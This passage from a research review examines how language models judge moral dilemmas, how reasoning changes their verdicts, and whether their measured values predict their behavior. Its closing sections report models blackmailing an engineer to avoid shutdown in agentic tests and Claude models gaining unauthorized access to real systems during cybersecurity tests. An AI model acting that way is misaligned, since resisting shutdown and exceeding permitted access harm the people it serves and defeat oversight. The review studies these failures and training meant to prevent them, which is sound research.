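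Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, as OpenAI had retired o1-mini. With the original prompts, the reasoning models again said yes more often than GPT-4o. Himmelreich then gave each model each dilemma 100 times in four wordings: the original, one with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No", one that described the case in full, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

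| Dilemma and model | Original | Options reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

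When the prompt describes the lever case instead of asking for advice, GPT-4o is as utilitarian as the reasoning models, so the supposed shift toward utilitarianism disappears. Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low score on the original prompt to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. On that prompt, it refused 21% of the time and gave no clear answer another 48%.

But refusals can't fully explain the low score, because even when GPT-4o answered the original prompt clearly, it said yes only about 45% of the time. The prompt that fully described the dilemma also seems to have asked for advice, yet it produced no refusals, so whether a prompt describes the dilemma or only names it may matter more than whether it asks for advice. In either case, the low score came from the prompt and is poor evidence of a deontological stance.

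Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini as a model that gives the utilitarian answer in the lever case without any reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". GPT-4 is a better example. It has no reasoning mode, and Engel and colleagues found it outright utilitarian in trolley problems and similar dilemmas.

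The footbridge result partly held up. When the prompt described the case, both reasoning models often recommended pushing the man, and the other two models never did. This difference did not appear with the original prompt because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 55%. But o3 said that pushing was permissible in only 9% of its answers, so even this difference depends on which question is asked. GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, calling the push permissible but not recommending it. Those answers are at least consistent, since an act can be permissible without being advisable.

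The results of such tests can change within days, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. In one accidental finding, GPT-4o said yes to the original lever prompt 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% on March 14, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers. A 16-point difference between two models could therefore come from testing them on different days.

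Neither study asked people the same questions, but surveys generally find that most people would pull the lever and most would not push the man. Compared with those surveys, all four models' answers favor pulling the lever more strongly than people's do, and o3-mini's answers go against the majority view on the footbridge when the prompt describes the case. Himmelreich adds that "utilitarian" may be the wrong word for a yes, because in people such answers can go with self-centered or antisocial attitudes rather than an impartial concern for everyone's good.

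### One model, with reasoning on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran a cleaner test by changing only the reasoning setting. Madur gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off, three times each. The scenarios included trolley problems, violations of moral foundations and current controversies such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework it had applied, such as utilitarian or deontological.

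| Model | Verdict changed | Framework label changed | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Labels changed more often than verdicts in every model, which fits the idea that reasoning mainly supplies new justifications. Some of these changes are noise, since even with the reasoning setting held fixed, a model's verdict varied across the three repetitions in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its label in 4 to 22. The labels also didn't move in a consistent direction. DeepSeek used the utilitarian label in 48% of its answers with reasoning and 43% without, GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and the deontological label slightly more with reasoning, and the other three models hardly changed.

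To see whether reasoning brought the models closer to one another, Madur used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would if their verdicts were randomly shuffled among the scenarios. Across all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

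The models had disagreed about 21 of the scenarios with reasoning off. Five models make ten pairs, and in these scenarios an average of 4.6 pairs disagreed. The verdicts split about evenly between yes and no, so chance alone would produce about 5. Alpha was therefore 1 − 4.6/5, or 0.08. With reasoning on, only 3.3 pairs disagreed and alpha rose to 0.23. (These figures imply that chance disagreement also fell, to about 4.3 pairs, because the verdicts became more one-sided.)

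The evidence for this convergence is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, and Madur notes that the more favorable test, with a p-value of 0.026, would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur also chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when retested, so a second run without reasoning might have shown some convergence too. The models had been unanimous on the other 79 scenarios, but with reasoning, four of these had one dissenting model.

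Reasoning changed about one verdict in five in scenarios where the models disagreed, but only about one in a hundred where they were unanimous. The rates in the table amount to about 25 changed verdicts, only four of them in unanimous scenarios. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.5 accounted for nearly all of the changes.

Reasoning may correct some bias. Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict depended on that detail in three of the ten cases without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one, and Claude and Gemini each stayed at one. The total improvement is four cases, so the test needs repeating on a larger set.

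Madur chose light reasoning settings, and Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, so the results are little evidence of what Claude would conclude after a thousand words. The study also has no human answers to compare against, so we can't tell whether the models converged toward people's judgments or away from them.

#### Heavier reasoning

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 settings, some of which allowed much more reasoning than others. The main analysis used 18 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would bring a greater benefit. Huang used ratings on several scales to calculate each model's stance on each dilemma, from −1 for keeping the rule to 1 for breaking it. Claude Opus 5's stance moved by only 0.06 between no reasoning and the maximum setting.

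*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports 40 runs of 18 dilemmas at each of Opus 5's effort levels, with no detectable effect of effort on the model's choices. But even at the highest level, the model wrote visible reasoning for only about a fifth of the prompts. Huang's maximum setting also let the model decide how much to reason, so Opus 5 may look stable partly because it seldom reasoned at length about these cases.

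Huang mainly studied the bias toward particular answers that Cheung, Maier and Lieder had found, such as saying "no" to both a question and its opposite. Without reasoning, Opus 5 favored certain words, positions and labels, but all of these biases were small at the maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.6-Luna had a different bias that reasoning did not remove: it favored whichever verdict counted as affirming the question, even after Huang balanced the words, labels and order. This bias measured between 0.16 and 0.42 at every level of reasoning effort, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias.

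#### Do the reasons drive the verdict?

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared the reasoning that models wrote before answering more than 600 trolley problems with the explanations they gave afterward. The reasoning leaned toward duties, while the explanations leaned toward consequences. Researchers who read only the explanations would therefore find the models more utilitarian than researchers who read the reasoning. The two should broadly match if the reasoning produced the verdicts, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt that it did.

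*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices typical of lower stages, so the quality of an argument did not indicate the kind of choice it supported.

Moral reasoning can still have an effect beyond that of writing more text. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two open models either reasoned about what was at stake before they acted or did a non-moral task of the same length. Reasoning about the stakes moved their choices further toward what they themselves judged right than the other task did. Most comparisons of reasoning on and off lack such a control, so they cannot separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of added length. The result concerns a model's agreement with its own judgment, so it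 doesn't show whether moral reasoning brings models closer to people's judgments.

### Exchange rates after reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues derived their exchange rates between lives from single-letter answers. In public discussion of these rates, they said the rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned first, but gave no figures for the change. They likened the rates without and with reasoning to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

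This is the most striking case in which reasoning seems to correct a bias, but there are other explanations. A model that reasons may interpret the question as a trade between two groups, and GPT-4o's rates also fell sharply when a critic stated the deaths explicitly. It may also give more weight to the number of people, which would lower the rate even if the favoritism were unchanged. Offering the model equal numbers of people from two countries would help separate these explanations, because the bias would still be present if the model favored one country after reasoning.

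Reasoning also doesn't give a model one fixed set of values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the models could reason before each choice, but their exchange rates still shifted with the writing task. When the researchers repeated the country comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning turned off, the writing task made a significant difference in 41 of 60 tests, compared with 22 with reasoning. The shifts were larger with reasoning, but they were harder to detect because the answers also varied more from one repetition to the next.

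*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) comes closer to finding that reasoning steadies models' responses. Reasoning made models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in the prompt. It also slightly changed the values they expressed, with the largest increases in hedonism and achievement.

### Blame for illness and access to treatment

Among these studies, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) offers the most informative comparison with people. It adapts a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues in which people read about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly, and Patient A has not. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off.

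People and models rated how responsible Patient B was for the behavior, for the disease and for being denied the kidney, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the behavior, people's ratings averaged 4.42 and the models' averaged 4.43. For the disease and the denial, models without reasoning gave lower ratings than people did, while reasoning models gave ratings close to the human ones. Turning reasoning on raised the ratings in five of the seven models, by more than 0.7 points on average in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash.

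People and models also chose whether to give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide at random. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models without reasoning and 9.4% for reasoning models, which nearly always chose the random option otherwise. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behavior as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Reasoning brought the models closer to people on who was to blame, but not on whether blame should affect who gets the kidney.

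The drop from 24.7% to 9.4% overstates the effect of reasoning, because the two groups contain different models. Llama 4 Scout, which has no reasoning mode, chose Patient A almost every time, which raises the 24.7% figure. For the seven models tested both ways, Hosseini and colleagues report only that reasoning, "if anything", pushed them further toward a random choice.

The preference for chance is surprising because models almost never flipped a coin in the earlier kidney experiments by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues tried the wording "flip a coin" here too, and the models still preferred it. The researchers attribute the difference to the scenario. These two patients differ only in their past behavior, so a model that disregards it has no other basis for choosing, whereas the earlier patients also differed in other respects, such as age.

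In most of the written reasoning behind such choices, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable commitment to fair procedure. The mismatch between models' reasoning and their explanations in trolley problems is a reason for caution, since the appeal to fairness could also be a justification for a choice that training had already made likely. The evidence is clearer that the models did not simply overlook the patient's responsibility.

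The human figures come mainly from Western, educated people. About three in ten of them also preferred a random choice. Hosseini and colleagues do not treat the majority's view as correct, because there is no consensus that a patient's past behavior should count against them.

### Fit with national surveys

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested whether reasoning helps a model answer as people in a given country would. They told models to answer World Values Survey questions as a person from one of 18 countries. A model scores 100 if it always gives the country's most common answer and 0 if its answers are always as far from that answer as possible. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained to reason using the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In a second round, the prompt included short statements of the country's norms, which a model had derived from survey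 answers to other questions on the same topic.

| Model | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Reasoning version | 64.13 | 65.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Reasoning version | 65.55 | 68.24 |

The reasoning versions of the Llama models had a better fit than the ordinary versions, but those of the Qwen models had a worse one. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoners make better use of the norms, but the evidence is weak. The norms helped the reasoning versions by only 0.3 to 0.4 points more than the ordinary ones. Among the reasoning models, the norms helped the largest most, which could be due to its size. Most of the improvement came from giving the models information about the country.

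One example shows how reasoning can make a model's answers match a population's less closely. Most Americans in the survey would not want drug addicts as neighbors. The reasoning version of Qwen, told to answer as an American, cited empathy and compassion and answered that it would not mind, a position that is easier to defend but differs from the majority's. After further training with the norms, the model cited American concerns about safety and gave the majority's answer.

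### Models that deliberate in groups

Models can also extend their reasoning by discussing a case with one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model rated the cases alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, which talked for up to six rounds and tried to agree.

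In personal dilemmas, where someone must harm a person directly, groups of models were more accepting of the harm than a model working alone. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high. The increase was largest for Gemma 3, at about five times, while for GPT-4.1 it appeared only in groups of three. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve pulling a lever, did not change significantly. Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, were reasoning models, and their ratings still shifted when they joined a group.

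Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rokosz and colleagues, who attributed the human shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences and found no loss of respect for moral rules or greater readiness to act. To look for the same cause in models, Keshmirian and colleagues used dilemmas that separately vary whether an act has the best outcome and whether it breaks a rule. The average pattern across the six models resembled the human one, but individual models departed from it. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were high, and Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of acts with worse overall outcomes.

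These explanations are less certain than the shift itself. According to the text, groups became more impartial between strangers and friends, but most of the estimates for individual models are negative on that measure and positive on willingness to inflict harm. The experiment also doesn't show whether discussion caused the shift, because the groups wrote far more text than the single models and were told to seek agreement. A single model that argued both sides for six rounds would be a useful control. The human figures come from earlier studies, so it is unknown whether a group of models ends up closer to a group of people than one model is to one person.

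### Closer to which people?

People's judgments can change with reflection too, so a reasoning model might agree more with people who have thought about a case than with people who answer quickly. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' judgments on 100 dilemmas with people's quick and reflective votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the quick votes 77% of the time and with the reflective votes 78% of the time, and the other models also agreed with both about equally. A few more minutes of thought therefore brought people's judgments little closer to the models', but this doesn't show what people would conclude after ideal reflection.

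Longer reasoning brings models closer to people most clearly in judgments of responsibility for illness. It may also reduce the effect of irrelevant details such as race, bringing models closer to a standard that many people endorse, even if their own choices don't always meet it. It moves models away from people most clearly in the footbridge case, where some reasoning models recommend a killing that most people reject. In the kidney case, models remain far from the majority view, and reasoning may move them slightly further away.

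A tentative explanation is that reasoning makes a model more consistent in applying a simple principle, such as saving the most lives or treating patients equally. Whether this brings its judgments closer to people's would then depend on how closely people follow that principle. Researchers could test this by giving one model and a group of people the same new cases, and varying how much the model reasons and how long the people have to decide.

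## Whether measured values guide what models do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. The two often differ because stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or what sounds respectable. For example, a shopper may tell a pollster that animal welfare comes first but buy the cheapest eggs to save money. Models learn from text written by people whose stated and revealed preferences differ, so theirs may differ too.

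In research on language models, "revealed preference" usually has a weaker meaning than in economics. Economists observe what people buy, but most researchers who study models describe a situation to a model and ask what it would choose. Nothing depends on the choice, so it is closer to a survey answer than to a purchase. A more demanding test is to give a model a task, such as writing an essay or advising a user, and check whether its measured preferences predict how it does the task.

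### General principles and specific choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) paired 23 general questions with choices in specific scenarios. One general question asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a self-driving car and decides whether to swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one or two other people instead.

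The team asked each general question in ten paraphrases to measure how often a model endorsed a principle, then counted how often its choices followed it. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in half the scenarios would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the moral questions, it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini.

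A gap of this kind isn't always an inconsistency. Someone can think it acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five people but not to save two. Some of the pairs also test two different preferences. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, but the matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asks which of two women he likes. Another pair asks whether models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then requires "she" or "he" for a nurse, which leaves no neutral answer. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to both of these set-ups but defends forced choices in general.

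Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), including Nottingham, studied how much the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the answers a model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, they tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. To measure stated preferences, they had the models compare the values in pairs, without any context. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

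When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between their stated ranking of values and their choices varied widely and was only about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The team then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and rose markedly across the other models too. Forcing a choice had meant counting weak preferences as firm, which made the stated ranking a poorer predictor of the choices.

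When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation instead fell to around zero or below for many models. Many of these models gave a neutral answer most of the time, which left few choices for ranking their values. If a model is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero is therefore not evidence that these models act against the values they state. "Depends" may also be the most sensible answer to a hard dilemma.

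Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated ranking by putting the ranking into its instructions before it judged the dilemmas. This did not reliably help, and it consistently moved the choices of Claude models further from their rankings.

Choices under uncertainty are harder to interpret because they depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A model may recommend treating a patient because it gives great weight to a missed illness, or just because it gives illness a high probability. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for its probabilities along with its decision, and calculate how bad each kind of error would have to be to best explain the decision. If a model recommends treatment when it puts the chance of illness at 20%, it must count a missed illness as at least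 four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because the patient is four times as likely to be healthy as ill.

Preferences fitted to a model's answers can also fail to predict its choices in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict the results of the final round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model won for itself. Errors about its partner's winnings and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

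### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests whether models' preferences motivate them, the way a person who cares about pandas might write a better essay if a sponsor promised to save some. The fitted utilities of the seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices, so each model had a stable ranking to test. Ackerman writes in a post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, that the rankings were mostly sensible but included some of the disturbing preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. For example, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe.

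The models wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third, with otherwise identical prompts. Three models then judged which piece of work was better, comparing each pair in both orders without being given the sponsor's promises.

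The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs. Leaving out ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. No model did reliably better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks.

On its own, this result could also mean that the models were unable to do better work or that the judges were unable to recognize it. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman ran the same tasks with two prompts that both promised a project at a children's hospital, but one ended with a plea for the model's best work. The work done after the plea won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was statistically significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could improve on their usual work and the judges could recognize the improvement. The table shows all four contrasts.

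| Versions compared | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort, no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", "You are a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for the task) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strong plea for effort did not raise the models' scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where they apparently did their best by default. If the researchers had used those tests, finding that incentives did not raise scores would have been uninformative.

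Some of the plea's effect may come from length rather than quality. The plea made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. Its effect still shows that the prompt could change the work in ways the judges noticed. The promise of a preferred outcome lengthened the same reports by less than two words.

#### What harmful causes add

The contrast with harmful causes changes only the sponsor's promise, so it tests whether the promise affected the models' work, which the plea does not show. One sponsor promised to fund bioweapons designed to harm particular ethnic groups. After the researchers excluded refusals, work done for harmful causes beat work done with no cause only 40.5% of the time, and 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts.

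Models can therefore do worse work because of its consequences, which qualifies the main result. Ackerman describes a hint of the same effect in the main experiment. Where the difference in utility was largest, the preferred outcome had an advantage, but it came entirely from the policy questions, apparently because models did poor work for policies they ranked low. Models may hold back for causes they reject without trying harder for causes they favor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, so the poor work could be a partial refusal of the kind this training produces rather than a sign that models generally act on their preferences.

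#### Other explanations

Larger differences in utility did not generally lead to more wins for the preferred outcome, and even a promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than no promise. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either. One reader of Ackerman's post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful causes had changed the models' work under the same kind of prompt, and that in their written reasoning the models took the scenario at face value much more often than they expressed suspicion.

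Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition. The researchers had not tested this, so the result is hard to compare with human motivation. A translator who loves elephants may work just as carefully for a client who has no interest in them, out of professional pride or a wish to win. If people's work also did not vary with the sponsor's cause, the experiment would not distinguish models from people who have real values. The interval also does not rule out a small effect of up to 3.6 points above chance, compared with nearly 27 points for the plea for effort.

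Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of incentives or of influence on behavior in other contexts. Their results support the claim about incentives well, at least for writing tasks and the seven models tested, which did not include the most advanced ones. The results do not establish the broader claim about behavior, because a preference can affect which option a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

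### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested recommendations directly in five leading models from two unnamed developers. Each model chose between every possible pair of 72 entities to which a user could donate money, and separately ranked 36 of them from best to worst. The ranking implied by the pairwise choices closely matched the direct ranking in every model, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

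In new conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, but the two-entity question acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

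The close match is unsurprising, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that judged one charity more effective would have a good reason to name it in both answers. The result still matters to users, because the preferences that researchers measure with odd-looking forced choices can reappear in ordinary advice. If a model preferred one group of people for no good reason, its charity recommendations might favor that group too.

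The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less. The correlation between preference and willingness to answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on the entities they liked most, they almost always said that the choice was a personal decision (96% to 99% of refusals). They gave this reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the entities they liked least, and appealed to neutrality more often.

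Refusals are better evidence than recommendations that a preference can influence something the researchers didn't ask about. But training that makes a model cautious about controversial organizations may lead it both to rank them low and to decline to discuss donating to them, without the ranking causing the refusal.

To test whether preferences affect the quality of help, Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. The team found no effect on more complex tasks that required a model to act as an agent, such as finding information or solving cybersecurity problems.

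As in Zhou and Ackerman's study, preferences had little consistent effect on how well models did tasks that would benefit something they liked. Slama's team found strong effects only where the model had to say something about the entities themselves. A model that values people unequally is therefore more likely to show it when recommending who should receive help than when translating a document for someone. Both studies mostly tested models with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning might weaken the effect on advice, as it weakened the exchange rates between lives.

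### The values Claude expresses in conversation

Researchers can also look for values in real conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*, using a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. About 91% of them were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation rather than just facts.

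To protect users' privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a person, read the conversations and listed the values that Claude's answers expressed or implied. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". It found 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers who checked the method judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

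The most common values concerned good service:

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

These five made up nearly a quarter of all the values recorded. Users' values varied much more, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8% of conversations. But the comparison exaggerates how much narrower Claude's values are, because the team counted users' values only when they were stated explicitly and also counted values that Claude implied.

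Other values depended strongly on the task. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. The values also depended on the user. When users expressed authenticity as a value, Claude often did too, but it responded to deception with honesty and "ethical integrity". It strongly resisted users' values in 3% of conversations, mostly when users seemed to want something that Anthropic's rules prohibit.

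This dependence on the task is a reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a summary of a model's values. The values may still be consistent, since a good doctor also talks about different things with a grieving relative and a colleague. How often Claude expresses each value is not enough to show whether its priorities change. To test that, researchers would have to find conversations in which the same two values conflict and check which one prevails.

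The study's great advantage is that it used requests from real users, but Anthropic was studying its own product. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues report that the values they found fit this aim well. A Claude model with the same training labeled the conversations, and it might readily detect those values or describe a doubtful answer favorably. The human check reduces this risk, but a reviewer can agree that a label fits and still miss a less flattering value that the model omitted. Anthropic released the list of values and their frequencies, but outside researchers cannot examine the private conversations. A stronger test would have models from other companies label the same conversations and independent reviewers search for missing values.

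The method also records what an answer expresses rather than what caused it. Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence the answer, and make no claim about the model's internal workings. An answer can sound concerned about a user's wellbeing because the model has learned that advice usually sounds that way. This distinction may matter little in an ordinary conversation, where the advice is the same either way, but it matters more in situations unlike those in the model's training.

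### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models acted as agents in fictional companies and could read emails and send messages. Some of them, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although Anthropic had trained Claude to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's blackmail mainly to gaps in that training, which consisted mostly of conversations and did not carry over to situations in which Claude could act.

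The researchers compared how well several kinds of further training helped Claude Sonnet 4 resist three such temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these rewritten examples lowered it to about 1%.

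The researchers achieved the same improvement with a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI never had to resist a temptation itself. What the model learned about advising others therefore carried over to its own actions. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate was 19%.

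A model might rarely give in to the temptations only because it had learned to recognize that kind of test, so the team also used a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehavior score in the audit, and training directly on temptations did not improve that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such direct training before its release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

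Training on documents without any conversation also helped. In another experiment, the team trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change the effect of other training. Two models trained on identical examples of good behavior could adopt different values, and so behave differently afterward, depending on which description of the intended behavior they had been trained on first.

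Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can thus accurately describe the values of a character called Claude without fully adopting them, which is another reason not to rely on stated values alone.

The evidence that good advice leads to good conduct comes from the developer's own tests, mainly on older models, and covers a limited range of situations. Anthropic's more recent assessments are less encouraging. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents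 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blames both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These accounts are compatible with the experiments on advice. Kutasov's team showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but that training on close copies of a test can fail to carry over. The team did not claim to have covered every situation. Narrow training can also succeed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a test that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models more than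 four times as large. All ten problems already had public tests that the agents could use to measure their progress. Developers would have no comparable way to check whether training had worked for a value that nobody has yet found a good way to measure.

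## What the findings can show about deep value agreement

Two people can give the same answers to a hundred moral questions and still value different things. If one opposes lying because it wrongs people and the other because liars tend to get caught, they will disagree about a lie that nobody could discover. Agreement is deep when it is based on shared reasons and would persist in new situations, under real stakes and after further reflection.

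No experiment has measured deep agreement between models and people directly. Anyone who infers it from the results so far relies on five premises:

- Models give humanlike verdicts on the cases that researchers have tested.
- They give those verdicts for the reasons people have.
- The same reasons will govern their verdicts on unfamiliar cases.
- Those reasons also guide what models do.
- The agreement would last if models and people reflected for much longer.

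Someone who is 80% confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% confident of all five, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. However, the premises aren't all fully true between people either, so a partly true premise can still support limited deep agreement.

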